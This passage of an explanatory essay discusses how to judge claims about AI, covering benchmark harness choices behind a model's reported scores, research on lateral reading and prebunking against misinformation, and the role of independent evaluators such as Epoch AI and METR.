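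OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol earned its 7.8% on the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times as high. OpenAI disclosed its choice of harness in a footnote. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the uneven comparison without a warning.

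The 62.7% figure isn't the "real" score either. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, which OpenAI's products don't do. With the memory features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The higher figure is the better guide to how Astra will perform in a product, while the lower one is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI ought to manage without the extra help.

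The check didn't require any expertise. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both numbers on launch day, and the programmer Simon Willison also found the second one on ARC Prize's page. Readers who feared that a machine had just matched humans at everything would learn that it had mastered one kind of game with its maker's memory features, while those who assumed that OpenAI was bluffing would learn that the test's designers were impressed.

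A company's page can also change after publication. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. The listed rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most such tests vary by a few points from run to run. A reader who quotes a score should note when she saw it.

### Checks that people can learn

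*Lateral reading* means leaving a page to find out what others say about its source. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford coined the term after watching ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students judge unfamiliar websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, a large professional body, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over gay adoption. All the fact-checkers found the academy more reliable, but only half the historians and a fifth of the students did. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and studied its design, references and title, while the fact-checkers opened new tabs almost at once.

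Teenagers can learn lateral reading. In 2022 Wineburg and colleagues reported on a trial in an American school district, where 271 high school students took six 50-minute lessons in it and 228 others had their usual classes. The students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. However, schools didn't assign students to the lessons at random, and the students knew they were being tested on this skill.

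Shorter training is less effective. Folco Panizza and colleagues ran two experiments in which 5,387 participants judged posts about science, to test a pop-up that advised people to look at other websites. The pop-up led more people to check, but it improved their accuracy only when they didn't already know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy more generally. Most people who see a claim about AI from OpenAI or Hinton already know the source, so a pop-up like this might not help them much.

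Looking things up can even backfire. In five experiments reported in 2024, Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked some people to search online before judging recent news articles. Searching made people about 19% more likely to believe a false article. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches turned up low-quality sites, which often happened when they searched for the article's own headline. Someone who searched for "Astra 99.9%" on launch day could likewise have found several news sites that had all copied the uneven comparison from OpenAI's table, and mistaken them for independent confirmation. Searching for the organization that ran the test would have worked better.

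Reader comments can also help in checking a source. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, a reader pointed out that the institute's report gave probabilities for several scenarios of AI progress without saying what they measured, which was how likely each scenario was to be the closest match to reality. A scenario can be the closest match without coming true. The institute agreed to correct the report.

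Any such training could make people doubt everything. They would then believe fewer false claims but also reject more true ones, and they would be no better at telling the two apart.

Training people to spot false news can improve their discernment, but it can also make them doubt true news. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave nearly 5,000 Americans Facebook's tips for spotting false news, one of which is to investigate the source. The tips cut the share who thought false headlines were accurate from 32% to 24%. They also made people slightly more doubtful of mainstream headlines, but overall discernment improved by 26.5%, and some of the gain lasted for weeks. The same tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues reported on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news stories about misinformation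 all reduced belief in both false and true claims.

Tips needn't have that side effect. Sacha Altay and colleagues gave some Americans tips on recognizing reliable news and others the usual tips on spotting false news. Both helped people tell true stories from false ones about equally, but the tips on reliable news did so mainly by making people more willing to accept true stories.

**Prebunking** means teaching people to recognize a trick before they meet it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about five manipulation techniques, including emotional language, false choices and attacks on the speaker. In experiments with 6,464 people, the videos helped viewers recognize the techniques and tell trustworthy posts from manipulative ones. When the researchers ran two of the videos as YouTube ads, viewers who answered a question within a day were about 5% better at naming the technique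 than people who hadn't seen the ads. The effect is small, but such videos are cheap to show to millions of people.

The evidence on prebunking games is more disputed. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed experiments on two of them, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, and found that players became more inclined to call any headline false but no better at telling false from true. In 2025 Almog Simchon and colleagues pooled 33 prebunking experiments with about 37,000 people and found that participants did get better at telling them apart, without becoming more suspicious in general. Some of that team helped develop the method, so there is reason to look closely at which studies they included, but the larger sample is still the better evidence.

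These trials used claims about health, politics and science, most of which fact-checkers could label true or false, but nobody can label a forecast of extinction that way. A video about emotional language might lead viewers to reject an account of AI risk because it is frightening, even if its evidence is sound. Lateral reading suits claims about AI better, since readers can use it to find out who ran a test and what others found when they repeated it.

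### Independent evaluators

Looking beyond a company's own page helps little if nobody else has tested the model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Epoch AI, the research group that made the set, tested the public version the following April and got about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model and the problems, and OpenAI may have allowed its model more computing time. But buyers could only get the public version, and without Epoch's test they wouldn't have known its score.

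Evaluators have interests too. Weeks after the o3 announcement, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This makes the original 25% harder to interpret, but Epoch's 10% is no less credible, since that result embarrassed the company that had paid. METR, another testing organization, doesn't take payment from companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access to their models.

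Outside tests can also correct people who are honestly wrong about their own experience. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Newer tools may well save time, but these programmers had used the technology themselves and were still wrong about whether it helped. Their mistake is a reason to be cautious about the survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI had doubled their coding speed.

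METR later examined Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that an index of the company's models' abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to Naam. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending may explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic has made strong claims about AI speeding up its own development, so METR's finding is stronger evidence than the company's own statements. But Naam also reports that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its judgment and have to rely on METR's reputation.
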